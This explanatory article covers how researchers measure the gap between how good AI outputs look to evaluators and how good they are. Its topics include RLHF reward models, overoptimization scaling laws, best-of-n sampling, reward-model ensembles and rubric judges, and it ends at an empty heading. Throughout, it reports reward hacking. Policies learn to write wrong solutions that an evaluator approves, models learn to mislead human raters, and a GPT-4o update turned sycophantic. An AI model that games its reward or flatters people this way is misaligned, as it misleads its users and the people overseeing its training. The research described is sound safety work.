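# Measuring the gap between how good AI outputs look to evaluators and how good they are after training

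## What is measured: true quality, perceived quality and the training signal

Developers train language models partly on approval. People, or models standing in for them, compare or grade a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that get higher ratings. The model being trained is called the policy. An evaluator is any person or model whose judgments of the policy's outputs an experimenter wants to measure, and the approval rate is the share of outputs the evaluator accepts as correct or good.

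The approval rate can go up because the outputs have become better, or because they have become better at winning approval while their quality stood still or fell. The approval rate alone can't show which has happened. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run in which the reward depended on how an evaluator model answered questions about each solution to a reasoning problem. The experimenters deliberately kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Late in the run, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had found ways of writing wrong solutions to which the evaluator answered "Yes". The run would have looked successful from the reward alone, but the experimenters could see the problem because they had the right answers to compare with.

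### How training uses approval

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps in preference training, which is usually called RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences, typically by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most implementations also subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

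The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's score

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss doesn't depend on whether that answer was right. If people reliably pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model that fits their choices best will score the wrong answer higher. Since only differences between scores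 count, adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward-model score therefore has no natural zero, and an experimenter cannot simply subtract "percent correct" from it.

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's outputs. It does similar work without a scoring head fitted to thousands of comparisons. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Its instructions are to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and not to favour an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant that wrote it. Judges seem prone to these biases. In some training runs, the judge uses a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The weights of the criteria marked as met determine the score.

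*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes fixed rules as a third kind of training score, alongside reward models and judges. A checker is a program that tests an output against an answer key, unit tests or a formal statement. Rule-based rewards often combine a term for correctness with a term for the required format. Such rules are hard to write for a task like judging an informal proof, where many different texts would be right.

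Whatever its kind, the training score is a proxy, a number that is easier to obtain and that training optimizes in place of what the developer wants. A reward model may agree with people on most ordinary answers and still do damage, because the policy doesn't stay among ordinary answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the policy exploits the regions where the reward model is inaccurate, and that the problem worsens as the policy drifts away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may get very high proxy scores even on fresh prompts, because the fault is in what the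 proxy measures.

### Three quantities

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which tested human evaluators on reading-comprehension and programming tasks.

True quality is how good an output is by the standard the experimenter cares about, such as whether a program works. Experimenters never measure it directly but use a gold standard, the best available stand-in. For Wen and colleagues, this would typically be the combined verdict of experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to collect for every output during training.

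The evaluator's belief is what a particular person or model concludes about the output, usually in limited time. Human evaluators take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

The proxy is the training score. When developers derive it from human judgments, it has the weaknesses of those judgments as well as some of its own.

The proxy can rise without belief rising, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern how good an output looks. Wen and colleagues cite a summarization model that an earlier group trained on ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a reference summary. The model learned to earn high scores with summaries that people could barely read. The proxy rose but belief didn't, so anyone who looked at the summaries could reject them. It is worse when proxy and belief both rise and true quality does not, because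 the people who might have objected also think the model has improved. This is also harder for training to produce. The policy receives only the proxy's score, not the later evaluator's verdict, so whatever it learns to exploit in the proxy must also work on people.

An example from outside an experiment came in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. In one exchange that Lambert quotes, a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model encouraged them. Lambert's explanation is that preference data can put too much weight on being supportive or confident and too little on being accurate. Conversations like that one have no answer key, which partly explains why the experiments rely so heavily on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

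When the evaluators are people, a rating is a noisy measure of what the evaluator believes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Annotators may have no real preference about a routine greeting or a stock factual reply. Asking the same person twice, or shuffling the order of the answers, gives some idea of how much of a rating is noise.

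### Four rates and two identities

Suppose the gold standard marks every output as correct or wrong, and the evaluator accepts or rejects it. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the evaluator accepts. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs on which the evaluator's verdict differs from the gold standard. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, defines these last two rates the same way, as conditional probabilities.

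Two identities tie these rates to correctness, meaning the share of outputs that are correct. Everything the evaluator accepts is either correct or wrong. Everything correct is either accepted or rejected. Subtract the correct outputs from the accepted ones, and the outputs that are both correct and accepted drop out:

approval rate − correctness = wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected

The error rate adds the same two groups instead of subtracting them:

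evaluation error rate = wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected

Here "wrongly accepted" and "wrongly rejected" are shares of all outputs. The share wrongly accepted is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of outputs that are wrong, so it can fall while the false positive rate rises. For example, if a policy goes from 50% to 80% correct while the evaluator's false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, the wrongly accepted share falls from 20% to 12%, because far fewer outputs are wrong.

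Comparing overall rates of approval and correctness can hide an evaluator's errors, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. If 50 of 100 outputs are correct and an evaluator accepts exactly 50, the evaluator may have judged every output correctly. They may also have tossed a coin for each output, accepting 25 wrong ones and rejecting 25 correct ones, or misjudged all 100. The difference between approval and correctness is zero in all three cases, but the error rate is 0%, 50% or 100%.

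Survey statisticians met this problem long ago. The U.S. Census Bureau sent a second questionnaire to households that had already answered the 2010 Census and matched the answers person by person. Among people who answered both by mail, the share recorded as Hispanic was 5.4% each time. The shares can match even if some people changed their answers, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. So the Bureau also computes a gross difference rate, which counts switches in both directions. The same arithmetic applies here, although the Bureau did not treat either questionnaire as the truth.

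The same subtraction applies to changes over training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, study programs that extract a final answer from a policy's text and score it. They call wrongly accepted answers false credit and wrongly rejected ones missed credit, and define net bias as false credit minus missed credit. The gain in score minus the gain in correctness equals the change in net bias, so a constant bias cancels out.

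Their work also shows why a score rising faster than correctness does not prove that the evaluator was misled. One of their scoring programs accepts a number only if it follows a required marker. At the start, two small models often left the marker out, so the program rejected many answers that a more lenient reader could recover. Most of the later gain in score coincided with the disappearance of this difference between the program and the lenient reader. Net bias can therefore rise because a scorer rejects fewer correct answers. An experimenter has to measure both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances to distinguish this case from one in which the scorer accepts wrong answers more often.

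### A worked example

Suppose a policy produces 100 outputs before training and 100 after, and 50 of each 100 are correct. The evaluator accepts 40 of the correct outputs both times, but the number of wrong outputs it accepts rises from 20 to 32.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 72% |
| Wrongly accepted (of all outputs) | 20% | 32% |
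| Wrongly rejected (of all outputs) | 10% | 10% |
| Approval minus correctness | 10 points | 22 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 42% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 64% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

Approval has risen by 12 points while correctness has not changed, and the whole increase consists of wrong outputs that evaluators now approve. The false positive rate has risen by 24 points, twice as much, only because it divides the same 12 outputs by the 50 wrong outputs instead of all 100. Headlines about the same experiment can therefore sound very different depending on whether they quote the false positive rate or the error rate.

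If the evaluator's false positive and false negative rates stay at 40% and 20% while the policy really improves, from 50 correct outputs to 80, the evaluator accepts 64 of the 80 correct outputs and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 72. The approval rate is the same as in the table, but the evaluator's error rate has fallen to 24%.

### What a measurement needs

To tell these two cases apart, an experimenter needs a gold standard that is not used in training. Once the policy trains on the gold standard, the gold-standard score becomes another proxy, and its agreement with the training reward is no longer independent evidence. The proxy-gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold-standard score for the same outputs, and it is meaningful only when both scores are on the same scale.

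The evaluators or the scoring rule must stay the same before and after training. If a stricter group grades the trained policy, the approval rate will change for reasons unrelated to training. Wen and colleagues also hid which policy had written each output, so that evaluators' expectations about the trained model could not affect their judgments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a training judge with a panel of three stronger judges. Both grade the same responses with the same rubrics and the same way of adding up the marks, so a gap between the two scores must come from the judging. A badly written rubric distorts both scores equally, though, so the comparison will not reveal it.

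Finally, experimenters have to measure before training as well as after it. The evaluator in the worked example was already wrong on 30% of outputs before training began, so anyone who measured only the finished policy would have attributed all 42% to training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, since rates from a fixed set of outputs may not hold once the policy's outputs have changed. Experimenters can also score checkpoints, copies of the policy saved during training, to see when perceived and true quality begin to diverge. Once a policy has learned to solve the easy questions, its remaining wrong answers are to harder ones, so Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting and the trained policy got wrong. Even then, a higher false positive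 rate may mean that the evaluator has become more lenient with all answers, rather than worse at telling right from wrong.

Researchers use several gold standards for true quality. Some treat a large reward model's scores as the truth and train the policy against smaller models that learned from its labels. Others re-score the outputs with a stronger judge or a panel of judges, or plant a known flaw in the evaluator so that they know beforehand what exploiting it will look like. In mathematics and programming, they can use answer keys, unit tests and formal proofs, and in reading comprehension, questions whose answers careful readers settled without a time limit. Where no key exists, they can collect ratings first and compare them with an outcome that the raters learn only later. Any of these standards can be wrong. For example, unit tests pass some broken programs, and a strong judge may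 miss the same errors as a weak judge.

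## Using a large reward model as the truth

Another reward model is the cheapest of these gold standards to use in bulk. Experimenters turned to it because tracking quality over a whole training run takes many human judgments. Estimating how often people prefer a policy's outputs to a fixed set of reference answers, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 comparisons. A curve with twenty such points takes about 48,000, and seeing how the curve depends on the reward model requires a new curve for each one.

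*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured one such curve using human judgments. The researchers trained a reward model on paid labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then optimized policies against it to varying degrees. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by the original posters. The reward model predicts how often people will prefer a summary, so the proxy (its predictions) and the gold standard (the labellers' choices) were on the same scale. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Summaries from a heavily optimized policy were long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still gave the rough gist of the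 post.

As a gold standard, human judgments are noisy as well as expensive. When Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers pairs of summaries from a policy without preference training, two labellers agreed about 71% of the time. They agreed about 60% of the time on pairs from a policy of the same size with preference training. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, from 70% to 62%. Some of that fall may be only because the pairs were harder to tell apart.

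### Replacing the labellers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and they labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, more than the roughly 65,000 in the human dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 for validation.

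The experimenters then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons to serve as proxies. They optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored its outputs with the gold model. The policy received only the proxy's scores, never the gold model's, just as a policy in ordinary preference training receives only the reward model's scores.

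Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores to make the starting policy's average zero. They divided the gold scores by their standard deviation and rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preferences matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible. They could then subtract the gold score from the proxy score.

### Best-of-n sampling and its divergence

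Gao and colleagues optimized policies with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps them fixed. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the starting policy, and a larger n means stronger optimization.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy's first answer was a ramble about mussels and clams, with a proxy score of −0.19 and a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the study's smooth curves come from averaging over many prompts.

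To measure how hard they had optimized, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

KL = average of log(P_optimized / P_start), taken over the optimized policy's outputs

The two P's are the probabilities that each policy gives to an output. The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. For best-of-n there is a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues had already used:

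KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from each answer's rank u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it on the proxy. A random answer's rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the chance that all n answers rank below u is uⁿ. The rank of the best one therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a random answer. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

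The derivation assumes that the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but a two-word reply to a riddle may not. When the formula is inaccurate, it places a point too far to the right on the graph but doesn't change its gold score.

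### Two fitted laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found simpler curves when they plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. These two formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α gives the improvement per unit of distance at the start, and β gives the rate at which further optimization reduces it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this fault, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

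Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The score returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). At that distance α − β log d equals β, so the peak score is β·e^(α/β − 1).

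With made-up best-of-n coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score with α = 1, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
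| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. With these coefficients, the policy would fall back to its starting quality only when n reached about 200 billion. An experimenter who stops at a few hundred answers may therefore see no overoptimization.

The best evidence for the best-of-n law is that it predicted results in advance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to data already collected, which any flexible curve can achieve. Their extrapolation of the reinforcement learning law from small distances to larger ones was a weaker test, because they had not fixed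 the law's form before seeing the later data.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to extrapolate well. The laws therefore describe how quality changes with optimization, but there is no comparably reliable law for the gap between proxy and gold scores.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out. A developer could therefore use results from a few small proxies to estimate the peak for a larger one.

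More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A reward model that gives both answers in every comparison an equal chance of being preferred has a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons. Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data on α and β as neatly as the effect of proxy size.

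When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold. This is somewhat surprising, because a larger model could plausibly be better at finding a proxy's weak spots. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

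Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, and for the same damage. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the policy from the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A divergence of 10 nats therefore corresponds to different amounts of improvement or damage under the two methods. The curves looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found a similar pattern with human judges. At equal proxy reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy.

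Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of reinforcement learning runs, in which they varied its strength. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score, which widened the gap between the two. In effect, the penalty did the same thing as stopping training early. This is the most awkward result for normal practice, though Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend heavily on their training settings.

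Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through training and fit a new reward model to them. If α and β stay the same each time, and the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, the reinforcement learning law predicts a final gold score β·d·log k higher than after a single stage. Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports qualitatively similar results from later work. Retraining slowed overoptimization but gave smaller gains each time. The survey also reports a similar decline for direct preference methods, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

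### Regression toward the mean

Some of the gap would appear even if the policy never exploited the proxy. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus random noise. The answer with the highest proxy score out of a thousand is probably good, but noise probably raised its score too. Its gold score will on average be lower than its proxy score, just as the top scorers on one exam tend to do a little worse on the next.

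Gao and colleagues give the exact relation for the case in which gold scores and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Measuring both scores from their averages:

expected gold score = proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the gold scores have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.5, the ratio of gold variance to proxy variance is two thirds. Answers that score 3 points above the mean on the proxy then score, on average, 2 points above the mean on the gold standard, and answers 6 points above on the proxy average 4 points above on the gold standard. The gap doubles from 1 point to 2 even though quality improves, so a growing gap between proxy and gold scores doesn't prove that a policy has begun to get worse.

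The ratio is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Regression toward the mean can therefore flatten the curve but not turn it downwards, so it cannot fully explain the downturns that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute these mainly to the proxy misjudging answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They interpret α as the effect of regression toward the mean, which makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and β as mostly the effect of the failures on unfamiliar answers.

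The argument assumes that very large errors are sufficiently rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. If the errors have much heavier tails than true quality, an extremely high proxy score almost always comes from a huge error. The average quality of the selected answers then falls back to its level before selection, even if error and quality are independent. Under independence, it can't fall below that level, because a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any given proxy score. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails are probably not the usual explanation. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

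### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simplified model and then test the answer with a much larger gold model. Their central result is a ceiling on how much any policy can gain:

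Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- Δ is the gain, the policy's average gold score minus the starting policy's.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold scores across possible answers.
- K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.
- M is the number of comparisons in the training data.
- p is the chance that any given answer would be a candidate for a new prompt. It stands for how far comparisons made on some prompts are of use on others.

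The model assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the starting policy chooses answers independently of those scores. The formula takes the minimum of two separate limits.

The limit from K comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence K between the two policies plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Aouad and colleagues take f to be t times an answer's gold score, measured from the mean, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed scores, the logarithm is t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes Δ ≤ σ√(2K). In Gao and colleagues' notation √K is d, so the limit is a straight line in d, which fits with the early climb of their best-of-n curve.

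M limits the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Of the answers in the data, at most about 2pM will be candidates for a new prompt. Even if a policy always chose the best of these candidates, its expected gain would be at most the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

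Suppose σ = 1 and pM = 50. The data then cap the gain at about 3.0, and a budget of 4.6 nats is enough to reach the cap. Ten times as many comparisons raise the cap by 22%, to about 3.7, and the matching budget to 6.9 nats. With best-of-n, that larger budget means sampling about 2,700 answers per prompt instead of about 270.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the ceiling is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers gives the full ranking of that set. Choosing from this ranking achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when the budget and the data are both large. A similar result holds when the comparisons are noisy.

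The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family as the gold standard. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 comparisons in all. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n.

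For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. When Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, so that about a third of them flipped, log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over so short a range the two curves have almost the same shape. With clean labels, √(log M) did fit the two larger proxies significantly better. The data therefore show clearly that returns to more comparisons diminish steeply, but support the exact form of the law less firmly.

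The divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons supports only about 0.7 more nats, though in best-of-n sampling that is enough to double n. The rule does not give an absolute budget, because nobody knows p for a real collection of prompts. The ceiling also does not predict how fast quality falls past the best point. The measured peaks are a best case, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best n, which a developer without a gold standard cannot do.

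Another reason for caution in applying the rule to reinforcement learning is that Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights a fixed pool of answers by proxy score, as an idealized version of training with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that trained policies use divergence much less efficiently than best-of-n, so a budget calculated in nats for best-of-n may not carry over. The gold scores for individual prompts were also visibly skewed, although the theory assumes a normal distribution.

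### Several reward models instead of one

The ceiling holds however the developer fits the proxy, so a better proxy made from the same comparisons can bring the policy closer to the ceiling but not past it. A developer can make a better proxy by combining the scores of several reward models, which together are called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' setup with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

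They compared three ways of combining the five scores. The first takes the average. The second takes the lowest, so an answer scores highly only if every proxy gives it a high score. The third takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalizes answers for which the proxies' scores vary widely. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the second and third methods showed no overoptimization. The average did when the labels were noisy, since one proxy that scores an answer far too high can still raise the average. Compared with a single proxy of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with noisy ones.

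In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works mostly by limiting how far the policy moves.

Coste and colleagues also reproduced the general shape of the original curves, which matters because Gao and colleagues had used closed models. They found best-of-n overoptimization hard to see without label noise, which is consistent with the slow decline in the worked example. In one group, the proxy with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize while others with better losses did, so validation loss may not be enough to pick a safe proxy beforehand.

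Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*, which used reward models trained on real human preferences. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But some faults remained because every member shared them. Summarization policies wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too wordy when rewarded for general quality, while assistants fell back on formulaic answers. Coste and colleagues' proxies all shared the same pretraining, so their ensembles were of the less varied kind. Later ensembles, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, use fewer computing resources by sharing most of one network between the members or by averaging the members' weights.

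### Errors that the gold model shares

Errors shared by the gold model and the proxy affect the measurement as well as the training. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models pick the best of several answers, then scored the picks with other reward models. Scores were higher when the scoring model came from the same pretraining run as the model that picked the answers, so the size of the gap depends on how closely the gold model is related to the proxy. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. Because its errors might match those of the proxies, they also used a prompted judge that was not trained on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold model and the proxies, and they name correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real human feedback.

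A more basic limit is that the gold score measures only how well a policy's outputs match another model's learned estimate of what people prefer. This would be true even if the gold model and the proxy had nothing in common. If people prefer some confident mistakes, a gold model trained on their choices will probably score those mistakes highly too. A policy that learns to make them will then raise both scores, and the experiment will count this as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention an earlier robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it was not. A gold model trained on those people's judgments could also have given it a high score.

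The riddle about holes and water is a small example of a gold model making a mistake. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

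## Re-scoring outputs with stronger judges during training

A reward model returns one number for a whole answer, but a judge with a rubric assesses each criterion separately. An experimenter can then have a stronger judge apply the same rubric and see which assessments change. Researchers have used this method to measure the proxy-gold gap on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check an answer.

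### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that much later work follows. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (an error to avoid), and the experimenters gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, the policy's reward is the share of this weight that belongs to criteria the judge marks as met:

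reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a rubric about blood changes in pregnancy has three criteria. The Essential criterion is to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, the Important one is to list three symptoms of anaemia, and the Optional one is to advise seeing a doctor. An answer that meets the Essential and Optional criteria earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. An answer that contains only the essential fact earns 0.5, and so does one that omits that fact but meets the other two criteria.

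The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes answers with above-average rewards for that prompt more likely and the others less likely. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better than the weighted sum.

Both the rubric and the judge used in training affect a policy's final score. Gunjal and colleagues tested policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Policies scored 35.9% when trained on rubrics that a model had written with access to a reference answer, and 32.0% when the rubrics were written without one. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained the same small model under five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and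 0.339, depending on the judge. The difference between the highest and lowest of these scores was about as large as the smallest gain from training. Several of the policies also learned to write very long answers. Under one judge, 97% of answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training.

### Why the strongest judge grades only checkpoints

Training involves far more grading than re-scoring test answers at checkpoints. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts. They went through the prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt each time, so the training judge had to grade about a million answers. Using three judges to re-score the answers to 300 test prompts at 20 checkpoints takes only about 18,000 gradings.

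Stronger judges also cost more per output graded. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token.

### The exploitation rate

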